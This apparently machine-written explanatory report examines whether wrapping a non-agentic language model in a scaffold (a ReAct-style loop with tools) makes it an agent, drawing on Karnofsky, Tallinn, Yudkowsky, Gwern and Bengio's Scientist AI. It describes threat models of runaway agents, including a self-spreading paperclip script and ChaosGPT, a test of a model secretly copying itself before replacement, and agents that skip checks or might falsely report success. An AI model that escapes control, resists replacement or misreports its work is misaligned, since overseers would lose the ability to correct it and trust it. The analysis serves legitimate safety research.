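# Can a Scaffold Turn a Non-Agentic AI Model into an Agent?

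## What models, scaffolds and agents are

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, for example by searching websites, running programs or making purchases. Most agents in use in 2026 consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which developers call a scaffold or a harness. Some proposals for safe AI rely on models that only predict or answer questions, and a standard objection is that anyone can turn such a model into an agent by adding a scaffold.

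### One call to a model

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able"). Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a language model as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary, the fixed set of all tokens. For the input "The cheapest day to fly is usually", the function might assign a probability of 0.4 to "Tuesday", 0.2 to "Wednesday" and a little to each of many thousands of other tokens. A small program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the function on the longer text, repeating these steps until it draws a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. If p is the function, x the prompt and y₁ … yₙ the reply, the probability of the whole reply is the product of the n terms p(yᵢ | x,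 y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, *Using the Messages API*, includes a literal example of continuation. A request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, contains a multiple-choice question about the Latin for "ant" and the start of a reply, "The answer is (". The model returns a single token, "C". A similar request to the newer Claude Opus 5.5 also returns the letter C in a single call, but this model generates some working first, and the one-letter reply uses 32 tokens.

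Calling a model doesn't change its weights (the numbers set during training). Anthropic's interface is stateless by default, so a developer who wants to continue a conversation has to send the whole history again with each request. The developer can also make up earlier replies in that history, and the model will continue from them as if they were genuine. Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation between requests, but the surrounding service holds it, not the model, and it expires five minutes after the last request. A chatbot seems to remember the previous question because software puts a transcript of the conversation before the new one.

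A model's context window is the text it can take into account in one call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives current sizes of up to a million tokens. Instructions, earlier messages, search results, tool descriptions and the reply itself all take up room in it, and accuracy declines as the token count grows. Everything in a reply comes from the context and the knowledge built into the model's weights, which Anthropic calls parametric memory.

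Suppose a person asks a model for the cheapest flight from Montreal to Lisbon on 12 May. The model's weights may contain information about which airlines fly the route and roughly what they used to charge, but not today's fares, so a single call can yield general advice or a plausible invented price. If the person pastes a current list of fares into the prompt, the model can pick out the lowest. In both cases the model only outputs text and does not buy a ticket.

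### What the training rewards

Two models of identical construction can differ a great deal in their training, and the word "non-agentic" fits only some of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to give higher probability to the tokens that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. It may well continue the flight question with several more travel questions, because web pages often list questions together. To make a chat model, developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's judgments of its replies. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raises the probability of the kinds of reply that raters preferred. Agentic training, usually also by reinforcement learning, rewards a model for completing multi-step tasks with tools. For example, a developer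 might have the model attempt thousands of flight bookings on a mock travel site, then raise the probability of the output sequences that ended with the right ticket at the right price.

In this report, a non-agentic model is one trained to predict or answer, with no training signal that rewards the effects of its outputs on the world. A base model meets this definition because it is trained to match existing text, which its predictions cannot change. A model with agentic training does not, because that training rewards effects such as a completed booking. Chat models are harder to classify. Training them to imitate sample answers is still training in prediction. But *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) points out that human feedback rewards outputs for their effects on the preferences of the people who evaluate them. Those people's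 approval is part of the world, and a model can earn it through flattery as well as accuracy. On a strict reading, a chat model trained with human feedback therefore does not count as non-agentic, even if it only answers questions.

The test concerns the training signal and does not settle what a model has absorbed from its data. Bengio and colleagues think that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Their proposal, Scientist AI, therefore changes the data as well as the objective. A preparation step would turn most ordinary sources into records of the form "this person claimed x, on this date", and the model would learn to estimate the probability that x is true. They specify requirements for that step but no finished algorithm. The proposal goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,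 2025), which contrasts an AI trained to pursue a goal with one trained to explain events and assign probabilities to its explanations. The second kind could predict what a thief or a negotiator would do next without itself favoring any outcome.

*AI Safety* (2026) distinguishes current frontier models from the Scientist AI predictor by whether training rewards predictions for their downstream effects. Measurements of agents built on frontier models may therefore reflect training that a non-agentic model would lack, so applying them to such a model requires care.

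### Scaffold, environment and agent

A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and calls it again. The terminology is still unsettled. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), "scaffold" came into use for what developers assemble before a run, such as instructions and tool definitions, while "harness" increasingly means the whole layer around the model. Some writers keep the two terms separate, but the distinction is hard to maintain in practice because the software reassembles the instructions and tools while the system runs. This report uses the two words as synonyms.

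NIST, the US federal standards agency, also distinguishes the model from the software around it. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Liu gives a shorter definition, "agent = model + harness", and notes that consumer chat products are already harnesses, with web search, code execution and stored memory. Most people who have used a language model have therefore used it only through a harness.

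That equation leaves out the environment the system acts on. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for office agents, defines a deployed system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment, meaning the files, websites, databases or accounts whose state an action can change. At turn t, the harness builds an observation from the environment's state sₜ and the history so far. The model then produces text that may include a request for an action, and the harness checks any request and carries it out if the rules permit. The environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁.

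The flight question can now become a task: find the cheapest flight from Montreal to Lisbon on 12 May and book it if it costs no more than 600 dollars. The environment is the airline's website and the customer's card account. The scaffold puts the instruction and a description of two tools, a fare search and a booking form, in the context and calls the model. The reply contains a line in an agreed format that names the search tool, the cities and the date. This line has no effect until the scaffold recognises the format and runs the search. The scaffold then adds the fares to the context and calls the model again. The next reply names the booking form and a fare of 540 dollars. The scaffold submits the form, but the website returns an error because another customer has just bought the last seat at that price. The scaffold adds the error message to the context and calls the model again. The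 next reply names a fare of 565 dollars, and the website accepts the booking. Each call to the model was the same kind of operation as the one that answered the original question, but the customer's card was charged because the scaffold acted on the replies.

The scaffold also limits what the system can do. Bisconti and colleagues give the example of a model that can damage files only if it has write access. Without the booking form, a model with the same weights and the same instruction could at most make a recommendation.

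Putting a model in a scaffold also changes its inputs. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) compare two inputs. The first is a paragraph telling the model that the company will replace its weights tomorrow and asking whether it would secretly copy itself. The second is the raw feed of an office workspace, which includes an email with news of an update, along with lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and gossip about rival laboratories, but no question for the model. They argue that answers to the first are unlikely to predict behaviour in the second well, though they call their evidence preliminary. If they are right, testing a model without a scaffold could give a misleading picture of how it behaves in one, however it was trained.

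In this report, an agent is a system that chooses actions toward a goal over many steps and adjusts to what happens. The booking system qualifies, most clearly because it made its second booking request in response to the first one failing when the seat was sold out. A script that fetches fares every morning and emails a model's summary of them does not qualify, because its steps never vary. A single model call does not qualify either, although *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats one as a degenerate case of an agent. The definition applies to the whole system and does not require it to have desires, so the goal can be just the sentence the customer typed.

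Accounts differ on which part supplies the agency. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the harness turns a "stateless text-completion engine" into a goal-directed agent, though the model still does all the reasoning. *AI Safety* places the agency of a Scientist AI system in the scaffold, which receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) places it in the coupling between the model and its surroundings. Some of this disagreement is about wording. But a few hundred lines of ordinary code contain no knowledge of how to plan a trip or recover from a failed payment, so when a scaffold that small "develops a plan", the plan's content has to come from calls to a model, and its quality depends on that model.

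METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### Tools, oracles and agents

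The distinction between answering and acting is older than current language models. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky criticised an early AI safety organisation for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

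Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that follow two steps. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely consequences and the alternatives to A, while an agent executes A. In the flight example, P is a low price and D is the list of fares, so the tool shows the user the 540-dollar seat and the agent buys it. Fetching the fares is already a small action, but Karnofsky allowed that a tool could have a few simple, safe, predetermined ways of collecting data and could otherwise recommend that the user collect more.

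He also separated tools from oracles. Both only answer questions, but in the discussions he had read, an oracle was an AI with its own utility function, which people either confined in a "box" or carefully designed so that it would want to answer helpfully. A tool has no utility function, so he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from it. Bengio and colleagues' non-agentic predictor is closer to a tool. They describe earlier oracle research as an attempt to contain a fully formed superintelligence, and aim instead for training that makes preferences unlikely to form at all.

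Reporting and acting overlap, because an answer changes what its reader does. A list of fares that puts one airline at the top, for example, will sell more of that airline's tickets. Under the definition given above, such effects bear on whether a model is non-agentic only if training rewarded the model for producing them.

Karnofsky thought his two steps were separable in nearly all modern software, so programmers could write the summary and leave out the execution. The same separation lets a programmer add execution to a tool. In the flight example, turning the tool into an agent takes a booking form, a card number and a few lines of code that call the model again after each result.

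## How the argument runs and what it concludes

The scaffolding argument extends that last step from a flight search to any capable model. It has four premises:

1. A capable model can state what a competent agent would do next, given a goal and an account of what has happened so far.
2. Ordinary software can supply the goal, a memory, tools and a loop.
3. The model and that software together act as an agent.
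4. Someone will write and run that software.

If all four premises are true, a model's non-agentic weights guarantee little about the systems people will build from it. Writers usually state one or two of the premises and assume the rest.

### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 rests on the fact that predicting what people write includes predicting what they do. A model that can continue a travel agent's work log can name the travel agent's next step. A reader of Bengio and colleagues' online summary of Scientist AI gave a simpler example, an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality. A program that runs this classifier on every legal move and plays the top-rated one is a chess player, though the classifier has not changed. Chess is a favourable case because the rules supply a short list of options and the board shows everything relevant, whereas someone booking a trip also has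 to think of the options. The most relevant evidence on this premise is how often a model gets each step of a long task right, how its errors accumulate, and whether it notices and repairs them.

The flight example illustrates premise 2, but each part the scaffold adds is a rough substitute for something a person has. The goal is a sentence in the context window, and the system can drift from it during a run. The memory is a set of notes or a summary, which leaves things out. There is little doubt that a programmer can write these substitutes, and studies of goal drift, compaction and tool use show how well they work.

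According to Bengio and colleagues, dangerous agency requires affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A scaffold supplies affordances in the form of tools, and it supplies a stated goal, but the intelligence has to come from the model. Premise 3 therefore depends on the assumption that stating a goal in a prompt can substitute for goal-directedness. Since affordances vary between scaffolds, as Bisconti and colleagues stress, a result from one scaffold may not carry over to another. The most informative experiments would keep the scaffold fixed and compare models with and without agentic training.

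Premise 4, a prediction about what people will do, has largely come true for commercial models, but it is less obvious for a model whose developer wants to keep it non-agentic. Even then, people could build a scaffold without the model's weights, because a scaffold only sends and receives text. Anyone who can query the model can write a loop around it, unless the developer notices and cuts them off.

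Discussions of tools and agents often merge three claims: that agency is technically easy to add, that agents are more useful than tools and so people will be under pressure to build them, and that a tool may itself recommend building an agent. One of these can be true without the others. For example, agency might be easy to add but yield an agent too clumsy for anyone to want, or agents might be so valuable that companies train them at great expense and never wrap a predictor in a scaffold. Only the first claim is the scaffolding argument itself, though the other two give reasons to believe premise 4.

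### Adding a loop to an oracle

An early statement of the argument appears in a phone call and six weeks of emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, made public. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype, supported the organisation that Karnofsky would criticise the following year. Karnofsky wrote his tool out in a few lines of pseudocode. From a fixed data set D, the program predicts an outcome f(a, D) for each action a in a fixed set A, and it reports the best action, judged by a utility function U built from the user's request:

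a* = argmax U(f(a, D)), over all a in A

Here "argmax" picks out the action with the highest score.

Tallinn replied that such a program would be unstable, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program to it. He imagined one that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The master program executes a* and then runs the calculation again. If it also adds the latest results to D, it can react to events.

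Two weeks later Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that adding such a loop was "rather trivial". Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", because a program that can only send packets might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human. He had already said that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless they connect the car to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting. He still called the oracle enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about a loop with a strange goal.

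Bengio and colleagues, who proposed Scientist AI, describe much the same conversion. They warn that a bad actor could ask their non-agentic AI what to do to achieve some goal, then keep feeding it the observations that follow each action. Their concession is good evidence that the conversion is possible in principle, but it doesn't show how well the resulting agent would work.

The loop looks easy to add in Karnofsky's formula because the formula takes the difficult parts as given. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation Karnofsky was criticising, made a related point in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He wrote that no real planner can check every possible action, so its answer depends on which plans its search method can easily generate as well as on the utility function. He used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard the search can be. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that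 some positions take at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A short loop relies on the model already having both the predictor f and a good way of searching A, and without them it repeats poor suggestions.

Most of Yudkowsky's reply would apply even if no one added a scaffold. He doubted that a powerful planner would be safe even as an adviser. If it reported that a certain DNA sequence would produce a protein that cures cancer, people might have no way to verify this. If the designers then told the program to prefer plans that users understand or like, it might select explanations that please and mislead them. He called the instruction to make suggestions and do nothing "just more English", since a programmer would still have to turn it into mathematics. His objection concerns programs that optimise what they tell the user, so it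 applies less directly to a model trained only to estimate probabilities.

### The pressure to build agents

Karnofsky expected AI to take the form of tools because he thought nearly all software makes suggestions to people. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software doesn't do this. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and a trading program places orders within microseconds. He thought programmers keep a person in the process mainly when that person can do something the software can't yet do.

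The pseudonymous essayist Gwern built a fuller case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic and uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If human review takes a fraction h of the time for each decision, no improvement to the rest can make the process more than 1/h times as fast. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed by improving its software. As the software improves, the person's share of the remaining time grows, and so does the gain from removing them. Gwern also cites "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. By around 2007, he writes, wins increasingly came from exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

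Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to collect, which examples to study and how long to think about each. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned by predicting the moves of human players, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can learn to take no action beyond answering.

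The economic half of Gwern's essay supports premise 4. The half about intelligence is a problem for premise 1, because it implies that a model trained only to predict would make a poor core for an agent. Gwern's example is a Go program that has only studied human games. It can respond badly to a hopeless ladder (a long forced chase of stones), because competent players avoid such positions and they hardly appear in its data. He writes that a tool's predictions may become garbage once events leave the range of its data. A company that accepted both halves would have strong reasons to want agents and to train them as agents, and might see little value in a predictor in a scaffold.

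Karnofsky later came closer to this view. In 2016, in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

Gwern's prediction has mostly held up. Ben West, in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern was winning, since people were making these models agentic as fast as they could. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists 2025 announcements in which OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google promoted agents, and attributes the effort to demand from users and investors.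 This is good evidence that people want agents but weaker evidence about scaffolding, because the companies that build scaffolds also give their models agentic training, and the announcements don't separate the two.

### Tools that recommend agents

*Tools want to become agents*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, argues that a tool could become an agent in another way. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing they own. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. The plan might do this indirectly, by copying the software into another design or by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

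One commenter objected that a user could ask for a plan "and stop". Armstrong answered that a system that stops after making a suggestion could still suggest building an agent. Others asked whether real systems would behave like this, and he agreed that the open question was how far a toy example generalises. He had introduced the argument as a somewhat weak one. It applies best to a program that searches for the optimal plan. A model that predicts what a knowledgeable person would answer may give ordinary advice, because knowledgeable people usually do. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* still raises the worry against that newer proposal, with the example of a question about curing cancer that leads to instructions for building an agent.

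Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, worked the idea into a detailed story about a text predictor. The model has better intuition than any human who has ever lived, but no wants and no memory between calls, and one call allows it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short shell script, a program made of operating-system commands, which works as follows:

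1. It stores the command for calling the model under a short name.
2. It stores a passage of text explaining that this is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow, and that the stored command will query the model again.
3. It sends the model this passage with a request for a list of ideas, one per line.
4. For each idea, it sends the passage again and asks for code that carries the idea out.
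5. It runs whatever code comes back.

The script has most of the parts of a scaffold. The stored passage holds the goal, the operating system's command line provides the tools, and the script loops over the list of ideas. But it has no memory, because no call receives the results of the code that ran before it, so the script would keep ordering paperclips after the first order had succeeded. Veedrac still counts it as an agent because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. It does not meet the definition given earlier, because it does not adjust to what happens.

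According to Veedrac, the model only has to produce what a helpful assistant with such a tool would plausibly suggest, so nothing in the story so far requires a hidden motive. The user then reads the script and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then considers what would have happened otherwise, starting with the possibility that the code "might have crashed and burned". One flawed assumption could break a subprogram, and the error could spread upward until the whole list of tasks failed. In fact, the script would fail as printed. Veedrac notes that the model made up the command for calling itself because it had no information about the real one. The script also misspells the variable that holds each idea, so even with the right command, the later calls would request code to implement an empty suggestion. The misspelling is probably Veedrac's mistake and not part of the story, but it shows how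 small an error can break a program of this kind.

In a milder outcome, the script places many orders or fails to log in to the shops. In the catastrophic one, a call to the model returns a suggestion to tell future calls how much time is left. Another call returns a new version of the parent program that passes this information on. Further calls add error handling, then a database of results. Copies spread across a computing cluster until the best-organised branch shuts down the others. The model is no smarter at the end, and all the growth has happened in the software around it. Veedrac thinks the agent part of such a system doesn't need to be clever and could be "a bunch of janky generated scripts loosely tied together".

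The catastrophic outcome differs from the crash only in how good the generated code is. Veedrac expects good code on the grounds that any sufficiently smart model can foresee something as obvious as a program failure, even within ten seconds of thought. That may be right, but Veedrac assumes it without testing it. The story does show that a user who wants paperclips, trusts the model and runs the script could start an agent by accident.

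### Three conclusions of different strength

People draw at least three conclusions from the scaffolding argument, and the premises support them to different degrees.

The argument does not show that non-agentic weights guarantee nothing. All four premises concern a goal that someone adds from outside, and they leave open whether the model has goals of its own. That question matters a good deal. As Veedrac acknowledges, the user in the story easily declined to run the script, but would have had a harder time if an intelligent agent had been working to get it run.

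A more modest conclusion is that non-agentic weights do not guarantee a safe system, because someone could build a harmful one around the model. Bengio and colleagues accept this and propose to address it with technical guardrails, security around the model's use, and law. In 2012, a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of Karnofsky's argument for tools, similarly wrote that a tool AI can become an agent relatively easily, and therefore doubted that the distinction mattered much for existential risk. The premise is sound, but the doubt goes too far, because a danger that arises only when somebody builds an agent calls for different precautions from one already present in the model.

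The most important conclusion is that when a model's weights are non-agentic, human choice is the only barrier to turning it into an agent. Karnofsky came close to this view in a 2012 essay. To the objection that people would build agents in a race for power, he replied that a programmer who did this would be knowingly ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the right response was security to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Human choice here includes a developer's decision to monitor access, a government's decision to punish misuse, and the way people write the scaffold. Bengio and colleagues would put any agency into explicit, audited scaffold code, so that people could inspect the system's goals there instead of inferring them from the weights. These precautions constrain only builders who are willing to follow them or can be forced to.

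This conclusion follows only if premises 1 and 3 hold at full strength. The model must be good enough that somebody who decides to build a dangerous agent from it faces no other obstacle. The competence reply is that the model is not good enough for this.

### The competence reply

According to this reply, the model's own skill at planning and recovering from errors limits how dangerous a scaffolded system can be. Karnofsky's "Probably though not definitely" hinted at this early, and much of the reasoning comes from Gwern's remarks on tools that fail outside routine use.

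The strongest form of the reply starts from the fact that a small scaffold adds no planning knowledge, so every good decision has to come from the model. Doing serious harm without human help would usually take a long series of such decisions, many of them in situations created by the system's own earlier actions, including its mistakes. A model that has only learned to predict existing text has had little practice in such situations. It has never acted, seen its action fail and received a training signal for fixing the problem. Its errors will therefore tend to accumulate, and calling the model more often will not help.

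A developer could fix this with agentic training, but then the model would no longer be non-agentic. This creates a dilemma for the scaffolding argument, because a builder who leaves the weights alone gets a weak agent and has to change them to get a strong one. Either way, the original model's lack of agency would have been a real obstacle, and turning the model into a dangerous agent would take far more than a few lines of code.

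Tallinn identified a weakness in this reply in 2011. He suspected that Karnofsky's planner was safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial respect, such as programming or predicting people. If so, the planner's safety comes from its limits rather than its lack of goals, and a more capable predictor would lose that safety. Anyone who wants a non-agentic model to be extremely capable, as the designers of Scientist AI do, cannot also rely on it being a bad planner.

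The reply also assumes that the scaffold adds almost no competence. A larger scaffold might run tests, restore a saved state after a failure, or generate many plans and discard the bad ones, so that the system makes fewer errors than the model alone. Some harmful tasks may also be short enough for an unreliable model to complete, particularly if it can try thousands of times.

The disagreement is largely empirical. If the competence reply is right, a better scaffold around a model without agentic training should bring only modest gains on long tasks, while agentic training should bring large gains even with a simple scaffold. If the strong form of the scaffolding argument is right, prediction skill should carry over to action with little loss, and a more capable predictor should become a more capable agent as soon as someone puts it in a loop.

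## The loop and the tools: turning text into action

Premise 2 of the scaffolding argument is that ordinary software can supply a goal, a memory, tools and a loop. The loop and the tools are the easiest of these to inspect, because a programmer can write the basic mechanism in about ten lines:

```
text = instructions + tool descriptions + task
repeat up to 20 times:
    reply = model(text)
    text = text + reply
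    call = find_tool_call(reply)
    if call is "finish": show the answer and stop
    if there is no call: result = "No tool call found. Use the agreed format."
    otherwise: result = run(call)
    text = text + result
stop and report "out of budget"
```

Programmers call this a ReAct loop, short for "reason and act", after the method Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described in *ReAct*. The first line puts the goal into the prompt, and the growing text serves as memory. Only `run(call)` affects anything outside the program. The budget is 20 turns, though many scaffolds limit money or tokens instead.

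For a flight search, the developer might use the tool descriptions to tell the model to write `search_fares(from, to, date)`, and `find_tool_call` then looks for text in that format. In the tutorial *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, by Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, a single search pattern does this by extracting the text between two markers. Many AI companies now offer an interface that returns tool calls separately from the rest of the reply, so the developer doesn't have to search for them. The loop also works without such an interface, so a developer can use any model that outputs text, including one trained only to predict.

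### Four turns of a booking

The flight task from the first section, with its limit of 600 dollars, takes four turns of this loop.

| Turn | What the model did | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote that it needed current fares, then wrote a search call with the cities and date | Found the call, ran the search and added the results to the text: 540, 565 and 610 dollars |
| 2 | Wrote that 540 dollars was the lowest fare and under the limit, then wrote a booking call for it | Submitted the form, received "fare no longer available" and added that message to the text |
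| 3 | Wrote that the first seat had gone and that 565 dollars was still under the limit, then wrote a booking call for that fare | Submitted the form, received a confirmation number and added it to the text |
| 4 | Wrote a finish call with a short report for the customer | Found the finish call, displayed the report and stopped |

The booking failed in turn 2, but the software handled the failure as it had handled the successful search, by copying the website's response into the text. The model treated the message as a problem and picked another fare. If the model had falsely reported that it had booked the 540-dollar seat, the software would have shown that report to the customer. The software would also have submitted a 610-dollar booking if the model had requested one, because the price limit appears only in the task text. A programmer could add a price check, but that would be a rule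 the programmer had chosen in advance.

Real scaffolds catch a few kinds of failure mechanically. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) explains the code of a small open-source agent that fixes bugs by typing commands into a command line. If a reply doesn't contain exactly one command, or a command runs for too long, the software adds an error message to the text and continues. It stops when it finds an agreed completion marker or the run reaches its limit on cost or steps. Lieret and colleagues, who built the agent, give the example of a model that opens Vim, a text editor that waits for keystrokes that never come. The command times out, the loop passes on the error, and the model can "pick up from there, hopefully realizing what it did wrong". A programmer can add a hint to the error message, but any correction has to come from the model's next reply.

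Gulati also prints a complete short run. The task was to test the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences that halve each even number and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. According to the conjecture, every such sequence eventually reaches 1. The task also asked which starting number up to a million gives the longest sequence. The model needed four calls:

1. It listed the files in the current directory.
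2. It searched them for existing Collatz code and found none.
3. It wrote a Python script and ran it. In about a second, the script reported that every number it tried had reached 1, and that 837,799 gave the longest sequence, with 525 terms.
4. It issued the completion command.

The six-step workflow recommended in the prompt included testing edge cases. The model skipped that step, and the software still accepted the result because it checks for the completion marker, not the quality of the work.

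### What the written reasoning does

In each turn of the flight example, the model wrote a short remark before its tool call. Yao and colleagues call such remarks thoughts and treat them as a special kind of action. At step t, an agent has a context cₜ of everything it has observed and done so far, and it chooses an action, such as searching or booking, from a set A. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of language. An action from L doesn't change the environment or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought).

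Thoughts can still help, because they become part of the context on which all the model's later output depends. Once the text says that 565 dollars is under the limit, the model is likely to continue with a call to book that fare. The model can also use thoughts to break a task into parts, pick out the relevant line of a long search result or record its progress.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and put one to six worked examples in the prompt. PaLM was a base model, so by the definition used here they had built an agent around a non-agentic model.

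The results were mixed. On a test with questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, the model could search for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. It answered 27.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts. The loop did slightly worse than reasoning from memory without tools, which scored 29.4%. On a fact-checking test the loop helped, with 60.9% correct against 56.3% for reasoning from memory. In a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, the model's success rates with the loop were 34 and 10 percentage points above those of systems trained specifically for those tasks.

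Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the failures on the Wikipedia questions by hand. Reasoning errors made up 47%, including runs in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Allowing more than seven steps did not improve the results.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the successes. In its experiments, performance came mostly from how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, not from alternating thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could affect it. If this is right, some of the skill in those early agents came from the people who wrote the examples.

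### What larger scaffolds add

Most larger scaffolds keep the same loop and add more calls to the model, or more text for it to read. The simplest addition is a to-do list. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, come with long prompts with instructions for the model to keep such a list during long tasks. The model writes the list, and the software keeps it available in later turns.

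A list can also do harm. In one run METR examined, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back to try another approach. METR's researcher speculated that the model has a strong drive to check items off a list and an aversion to unchecking them.

A sub-agent is a second run of the loop, with its own text, that the first run can start the way it calls a tool. For a complicated trip, the main agent might start one sub-agent to compare flights and another to compare hotels, then read only their final reports. Anthropic describes two arrangements in its September 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5.1. In one, a lead agent can start any number of sub-agents, each of which receives the lead's instructions but not the original task. In the other, five equal agents all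 get the whole task, work on separate copies of the code and send each other messages. On a test that involves rebuilding existing programs, the team of five reached a middling score in half the time a single agent needed. The lead-agent arrangement had the highest final score. Both used more tokens than a single agent to reach a given score.

Triframe, a scaffold that METR designed for its evaluations, spends its extra calls on each individual action. Before every action, it goes through these steps:

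1. One call to the model, the advisor, produces advice on strategy.
2. Several parallel calls, the actors, each propose an action.
3. Several more parallel calls, the raters, compare the proposals.
4. The software carries out the proposal with the highest rating.

After the failed booking, for example, the advisor might suggest staying with the same date. One actor might then propose the 565-dollar fare, another a new search, and a third a different airport. With three actors and two raters, a single action takes six calls. In the last step, the software picks the action with the highest score. This is closer to choosing an action than what it does in the simple loop, but the scores still come from the model.

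The arrangement of these parts can affect results considerably. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a set of questions for AI assistants and found that the same model's score differed by up to 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold.

### Early agents

People began connecting language models to tools before there was an established method. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering outside access to its GPT-3 model, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run autonomously. ReAct followed in October 2022. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two programs built around OpenAI's GPT-4, brought the idea to a wide public in the spring of 2023. Both had the model break a goal into subtasks, work through them, reorder the remaining ones and judge when each was finished.

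These programs were quick to build. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a post from April 2023, reports that BabyAGI took about three days, with GPT-4 writing all the code. The post calls the results limited and error-prone but predicts rapid improvement and an internet full of such programs within a year.

Readers who had tried them were less impressed. One had spent several days with both programs and was surprised at how hard it was to get useful multi-step work out of them. Even when the task was to write a series of blog posts from a list, the model went off track in a way the reader had not seen in ordinary chats. The reader thought this was because a person in a chat constantly gives hints and asks for a new answer when the model misunderstands, and "I think I was underestimating how much work" those corrections were doing. The loop sent the next message automatically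 but did not catch wrong replies as a person would.

Somebody also gave Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. A commenter who watched a video of it had expected it to wander around its goal without making progress, but found that it did even worse.

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about why Auto-GPT failed. One argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way around the world, even a bare-bones wrapper should be enough, so the failure was evidence against the whole approach. Another, who had spent a long time getting ChatGPT to run games of Dungeons & Dragons, had found that some arrangements of prompts worked far better than others. Later models showed that the first commenter was right that a bare-bones wrapper can be enough, which suggests that the failures of 2023 had more to do with the models of the time than with the approach.

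### How small a competitive scaffold is now

Programming offers the best evidence on this question because a software project's tests can check a fix automatically. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from public software projects. An agent receives a report or request along with the code, and succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. In March 2024, researchers at Princeton released SWE-agent, a scaffold with special tools for viewing and editing files, which solved 12.47% of the full set of 2,294 problems.
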